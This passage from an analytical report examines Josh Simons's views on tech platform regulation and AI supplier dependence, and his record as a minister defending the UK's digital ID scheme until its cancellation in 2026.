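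A ban would keep children away from ranking systems but would not change how those systems affect adults. Damages would make a company pay for harm and give it a reason to redesign its product, but its executives would still choose the new design. Neither gives citizens the continuing say that Simons proposed in his book, which argued for treating Facebook and Google as democratic utilities. Amnesty International USA is closer to the book on this point. It calls bans "blunt tools" and wants governments to make the platforms fundamentally overhaul how they operate.

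None of Simons's known speeches, articles or interviews as an MP calls for utility-style regulation, a new regulator or competition measures against these companies. He asked for child protection and better regulation in general terms, and in a speech in February 2025 he welcomed access to data for researchers. He may have said more in a public conversation on "AI and Governance", which the University of Oxford (2025) advertised for 26 February, two weeks after that speech, but no transcript or recording appears to be available.

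He was free to discuss technology companies for more than a year before he became a minister, so his ministerial posts do not explain the omission. British law may explain some of it. Ofcom already enforced the Online Safety Act, and the Competition and Markets Authority could impose special rules on the largest digital companies, so Britain needed a new regulator less than America did. But neither body offered anything like the citizen juries or mini-publics that he had once considered the most critical part of the plan, and he could easily have asked for a pilot of one.

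### Dependence on large suppliers

In the Wigan article, Simons is also relaxed about who makes the technology. He writes that the town's future is "not about building cutting-edge large language models" but about using data and AI in businesses that make physical things. That is sensible for Wigan, which could not afford to train such a model, but critics of Labour's AI policy see a danger in taking the same approach nationally. In *Code Dependency*, which seems to date from early 2025, Shearer and Davies point out that a handful of companies own the enormous computing power that advanced models need, and that start-ups and supposedly open projects rent from them. They argue that if the government pushes every department and business to adopt AI without changing who owns this infrastructure, it increases those companies' income and their hold over public services.

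They give the example of Babylon Health, which told the NHS that its chatbot would save money because many patients would no longer need a GP. The savings did not appear, and the company collapsed. A journalist in the New Statesman (2026) raised a different risk, that the models might reflect the politics of the people who control them. An unnamed person who had worked on the government's use of AI took this concern seriously and described a power struggle between engineers, owners and politicians. Anonymous testimony is hard to weigh, however.

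The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed more public computing power, a Sovereign AI body and support for "homegrown" companies, so that Britain would gradually rely less on foreign ones. Shearer and Davies welcome the public computing but doubt that British ownership is enough, since a British company can also seek a monopoly, or sell itself to an American company as DeepMind did to Google. They would give companies public support only in return for ownership stakes, shared datasets or open models.

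They are right that a company's nationality makes little difference, as Wigan's reliance on the British firm Agilisys shows. Their conditions would be harder to impose than they suggest, because a company with better offers elsewhere can refuse them. The state has the most bargaining power where it holds something scarce, such as NHS records. Simons wanted the public to own and control health data, which could have supplied this bargaining power, but as an MP he did not connect the two arguments. The same dispute covered who would build digital ID, until Burnham abandoned the scheme in July 2026 (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

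Simons does not appear to have published an article on AI since he left Parliament, but he may have had some influence in private. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* named Simons as one of Burnham's main advisers on AI and recalled Simons's proposal for "utilities for democracy". According to Manthorpe, Burnham's team wanted to reduce dependence on the United States but had not worked out how. Some people expected Simons to get a senior job in Downing Street. In September, Facebook posts claimed that he was running its policy unit, but Full Fact's *Facebook posts wrong to claim former Makerfield MP is new head* (2026) found that this was false.

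## His statements as a minister on digital ID and government data

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the digital ID scheme in late September 2025, less than three weeks after making Simons a minister. Most of Simons's known statements on technology as a minister concern this scheme. Because he had to defend it whatever he thought, his answers are better evidence of what the government promised than of what he believed. Some of them include his own reasoning, usually where he talked about data.

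### What digital ID was for

The ID would have been a credential on a person's phone. The consumer group Which? (2026) describes it as an optional item in the government's digital wallet that would carry a name, date of birth, nationality and facial image. Britain already had One Login, a sign-in service for government websites. Darren Jones, the cabinet minister who led the policy, told MPs that the new ID would go further by proving who the user was, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New digital forms of ID* (2026).

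Ministers said employers would use the digital ID to check that new staff had the right to work in Britain, which Starmer hoped would deter illegal migration. They said it would also help public services exchange facts about a person. For example, a parent applying for help with childcare costs would prove her identity in the app and agree to let the childcare service ask the tax office whether she earned less than the limit. The tax office would answer yes or no without handing over her tax records.

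The Cabinet Office took over the digital ID scheme in October 2025, as PublicTechnology's *Government ditches plan for mandatory digital ID in employment checks* (2026) reports, and the technology department was to build it. Simons was the junior minister responsible, and from January he worked in both departments. The Home Office also had a stake because it runs immigration. Dunlop and Rutter's Institute for Government comment, *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, says it was unclear which department would eventually have managed the technology and paid for it.

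### "Garbage in, garbage out"

On 22 January 2026, Meg Hillier, a Labour MP who had chaired the Public Accounts Committee, told Simons that government departments had 13 different ways of recording an address. He replied that digital ID was vital because of data, which would matter even more "in the future age of artificial intelligence". He also recalled a saying from his years in AI, "garbage in, garbage out" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

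He had explained his reasoning more fully on 3 November 2025, in evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee on the troubles of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). An MP asked why departments were so bad at sharing data. According to the committee's *The work of the UK Statistics Authority* (2025), Simons said that people think they only need to combine the spreadsheets. Often "the number means something different" in each place, such as each NHS trust, because each produces it differently. Departments therefore have to agree on how to produce data before they can usefully share it.

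Two hospitals could both report an average wait of ten weeks even though one counts from the day the GP sends a referral and the other from the day its own staff enter it on a computer. A predictive tool trained on the combined records would treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference between patients. Simons didn't mention AI at the hearing, but the point follows from his book, which treats data as the product of people's choices. No government position required him to make it, so it is probably the best evidence of his own thinking from his time in office.

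On 15 January Simons told MPs that the digital ID credential would help "every time there is an information boundary problem". His own view in November counts against this, and the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) is closer to that earlier view. The auditors point out that once the government has verified a person's identity, it must still match that person to the right record in every system, which is hard because its data are fragmented and of poor quality. In the December debate Simons described a man in a Hindley pub who was trying to transfer basic information from Bolton council to Wigan council. Digital ID could have proved the man's identity to both councils, but it could not have made their records compatible. When Hillier pressed him on this, Simons pointed to a separate programme in the technology department to improve data.

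### Who answers for official statistics

Simons introduced himself to the November committee as someone who had written a book about "how democracy should think about data". He said a democracy must be able to "see in order to make good decisions", even when the information is uncomfortable for those in power. He said the ONS was failing at this, and that the Bank of England and the Treasury, among others, felt they could not necessarily rely on its labour market figures.

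The committee asked how ministers could supervise the ONS without pressuring its statisticians. Simons distinguished democratic accountability from operational independence. He said that because civil servants staff the ONS, ministers must answer to Parliament for whether it works and step in when it does not, but that the Cabinet Office must "never interfere in the production of statistics".

That distinction is sensible, but Simons had trouble applying it at the same hearing. Luke Taylor, a Liberal Democrat, said that an MP had asked for ONS figures on the number of public sector workers, and that the Cabinet Office had discarded the ONS's analysis and written its own. Simons replied that a minister could take data for a parliamentary answer "from anywhere". The chair, Simon Hoare, objected that ministers could then replace an awkward figure with a flattering one. Simons said he had not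 meant this, and that if an MP asks for ONS data, the minister should provide it and may add context.

The official beside him, Catherine Little, knew of no case in which the department had altered ONS data. But a minister can mislead people by how he comments on a statistic, even without changing it. Simons's principle covers how statisticians produce a number but little of how politicians present it.

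### The petition debate

Simons answered questions on digital ID for the Cabinet Office on 4 December 2025. He promised a free credential for everyone over 16 and a major consultation in the new year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025). The Conservative spokesman, Mike Wood, asked how many people had passed the Home Office's existing right-to-work check and later turned out to have no such right. Simons said only that the current system was "not fit for purpose". He gave no figure, although one would have helped show whether Britain needed a new system.

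Four days later MPs debated a petition against the scheme. It had nearly 3 million signatures, the second-highest total on record for a parliamentary petition, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Simons refused to take interventions and spoke over a lot of noise. Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025) records his speech, which set out three principles he said he had introduced: the system would be inclusive, secure and useful.

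He used "inclusive" to mean that nobody would be excluded, including people without smartphones or passports, who could get help at post offices and libraries. "Secure" meant protection against cyber-attacks and identity fraud, designed with the National Cyber Security Centre. "Useful" meant that people would want the ID because it saved them trouble.

He also made some firmer promises. Services would share a person's data only with that person's consent, and would hold only the data a stated purpose requires (data minimisation). Parliament would vote on what the ID could be used for. The police would not stop people and ask for the ID: "No card, no papers, no police." The government would build the system itself, "not outsourcing it and not leaving it to private companies".

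His strongest argument was inclusion. In January he said that about 10% of British citizens had no traditional form of ID, and people without it can struggle to open a bank account or start a job. His plan for those who would stay offline was much less clear. When Hillier asked for proper alternatives so that they would not get a worse service, Simons talked about a drive to help more people get online.

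His promise on outsourcing also became vaguer. When the Conservative Alicia Kearns asked him in January to rule out foreign companies, he said the scheme would support British ones and that foreign companies "will not be subject to procurement in the usual way". It is unclear whether that would have excluded them. He did not contradict himself, since a state can own a system and still buy parts of it, but he had given the petition's supporters a simpler impression.

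He ended the December speech with his own arguments, saying he had written a book about making sure that "democracy controls data, not the other way around". He complained that private interests alone often decide how ordinary people encounter technology, and presented digital ID as a public alternative. In his work on Facebook and Google, he had wanted to make private infrastructure accountable to citizens. The state would own the digital ID infrastructure, which in principle makes it easier to hold to account but also gives the state more power that it could abuse.

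### One database or many

Many opponents feared that the scheme would gather everyone's details in one place. According to Westminster Brief, an MP citing evidence to a select committee said in the petition debate that "digital hygiene" across government was too poor to support a mandatory scheme. Simons said in the same debate that "we are not creating a centralised master database". The system would be federated, so each department would keep its own records and answer specific questions from the others, and the law would limit what they could exchange.

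On 15 January 2026 Simons promised "no central data storage, beyond data that the Government already hold". Later in the same session John Whittingdale, a Conservative, asked him to promise that the police would not get "the digital ID database" for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Simons replied, "The digital ID database will be based on the principle of data minimisation" (Hansard, 2026). Because he was repeating Whittingdale's phrase and had already promised no new central storage, his reply is weak evidence of a change of plan.

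Both statements can be true of a federated design. Whoever issues an ID needs a record of who has one, to cancel it when a phone is stolen and to stop one person from getting two. That record is a database, but it needs to hold little more than the facts on the credential, while tax and benefit records stay where they are. Estonia, which Simons cited as a model, has a central population register with basic facts about each resident, and its public bodies keep their other data separately. Dunlop and Rutter also understood the British plan as one that kept data within departments. So Simons's denial was probably accurate, though he would have been clearer if he had said in December what data would be held centrally.

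Separate databases protect people less if every department uses the same number for a person, because anyone with access to two sets of records can then join them. According to the National Audit Office, some countries avoid this by using different identifiers in different parts of government. Simons did not say in any of these answers which approach he preferred.

He also left Whittingdale's question unanswered. In December he promised that officers would not demand the ID in the street, but that promise did not address whether they could search its facial images. Even a small database would be useful for such searches if it held most adults' faces.

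The right-to-work checks would also have created new data. Simons said each digital check would leave a record, which the government would use to pursue employers who hired people illegally. The tax office already knows where most people work, so the extra intrusion might have been modest. But his promise about consent could not sensibly have covered these records, because employers who broke the law would have refused to give it.

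### Optional ID, compulsory checks

Starmer first said digital ID would be compulsory for anyone starting a job. He dropped that requirement in January 2026, less than a week after Simons's promotion, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government backtracks on plans for mandatory digital ID*. The obligation on employers remained.

| Date | Government digital ID | Right-to-work checks |
|---|---|---|
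| September 2025 | Compulsory for people starting a job | Compulsory, using the new ID |
| January 2026 | Optional | Compulsory, and digital by the end of the Parliament |
| July 2026 | Cancelled | Still compulsory for employers |

Jones later said that under the revised plan, from 2029, a new employee could scan a passport and their own face with a phone, or use a private verification company such as Yoti. Employers would still have the legal duty to check. Simons drew the same distinction on 15 January, when Christine Jardine, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether compulsory digital checks made the scheme compulsory "by the back door".

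The distinction was real, but Jardine had a point. Simons told the House that about a quarter of British citizens had no passport. If the scheme gave them no other convenient way to pass a digital check, many of them would have needed the optional ID to get a job.

He never explained why the policy had changed. When a Conservative asked why the government had consulted nobody before announcing the plan or before reversing it, he said he had "clarified" the position. A week later another Conservative said the government had made a U-turn on compulsory ID, and Simons replied, "It has not been." This was the government's line, and it doesn't show whether he had wanted ID to be compulsory. In March a Home Office minister, Mike Tapp, said slightly more, confirming that officials had raised concerns about the common travel area, which lets British and Irish citizens live and work in each other's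 countries.

Opponents also doubted that new checks would deter employers who already ignored the old ones. Simons answered that digital records would show which businesses had carried out checks, so the authorities could pursue the rest. The records might expose a restaurant with twenty people on its payroll and no checks, but they would be less useful against one that paid undeclared workers in cash.

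Several MPs asked for a guarantee that the digital ID would never become compulsory. Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat, called a voluntary scheme "just a mandatory scheme for slow learners". Simons pointed to safeguards in the planned legislation. When Sarah Pochin of Reform UK demanded a yes or no answer, he replied by praising Labour's record of building public goods, according to Westminster Brief's *Digital ID* (2026). No Parliament can bind its successors, so a guarantee would have had little legal force, but he could at least have stated the government's intention.

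He also weakened a promise. Early in the session he said that access to public services would not depend on having the ID. When John Lamont, a Conservative, later asked whether this applied to childcare, Simons did not confirm that it did and said that details would follow the consultation.

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) feared that digital ID would become compulsory in practice through everyday use. In its response to the consultation that May, it cited India, where people struggle to buy a train ticket or get a SIM card without a supposedly voluntary digital ID. Simons had presented India as a success, twice telling MPs that its scheme saved an estimated $10 billion a year. That figure is doubtful, because in 2018 the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera found that a similar World Bank estimate was based on the total value of the payments involved, not the savings.

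The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had estimated that the government's digital ID scheme would cost £1.8 billion over three years. Simons said that ministers did not recognise this figure, but he offered no other because, he said, they had not yet made the main design choices.

### The consultation and the end of the scheme

Simons promised in December that he would travel "up and down the country" to hear how people wanted digital ID to work. He had resigned by the time Jones opened the consultation on 10 March 2026. Jones told the Commons that the consultation would go further than any the government had held before, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2026).

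The government set out its consultation in *Making public services work for you with your digital identity*, where Simons's three principles had become "useful", "inclusive" and "trusted". It said that nobody would be legally required to hold or show the ID, and that it would make key design decisions only after the consultation. The public had eight weeks, until 5 May, to answer a survey or write in. A People's Panel of 100 to 120 people, chosen by lot to represent the population, would then discuss the policy in depth and finish by 21 June.

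The panel resembled the "mini-publics" that Simons and Ghosh had proposed for Facebook and Google in 2020, but it had less authority. The mini-publics were meant to be permanent, while the panel would meet for a few weeks and ministers promised only to consider its views carefully. It is unclear how much Simons had to do with the panel, since Jones told MPs that he had personally asked for a different kind of consultation.

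A bigger problem was that Starmer had announced the digital ID scheme before consulting anyone, whereas Simons argues in his book for public debate about what a system is for. In December Simons called his three principles "non-negotiable" and said the consultation would be used to decide how to apply them. The public could help choose the ID's uses and safeguards, which is more than many consultations offer, but ministers had already decided to build it. However, Simons promised a parliamentary vote on the law, so MPs could still have rejected the scheme.

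In June the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026) announced a group of outside advisers. The following month, two days before Burnham became prime minister, his spokesperson said that he would drop the scheme and put the time and resources into needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Burnham had been sceptical since the week the scheme was announced, and had worked on Labour's earlier, failed ID card scheme as a junior minister in the 2000s. Dunlop and Rutter think he was right to stop early, but point out that the scheme had never had its own funding, so dropping it freed no real money to spend elsewhere. They suspect that people who took part in the consultation felt they had wasted their time. The government does not appear to have published a response or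 the panel's conclusions.

One Login and the private verification industry have continued after the scheme ended. The National Audit Office counts 275 companies in the industry, which carry out checks such as those on the right to work or rent. Dunlop and Rutter expected right-to-work checks to become digital anyway. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* that certified private verification was close to becoming mandatory. Simons had told MPs he was proud not to be leaving digital ID to private companies, but they now look likely to carry out much of the verification.
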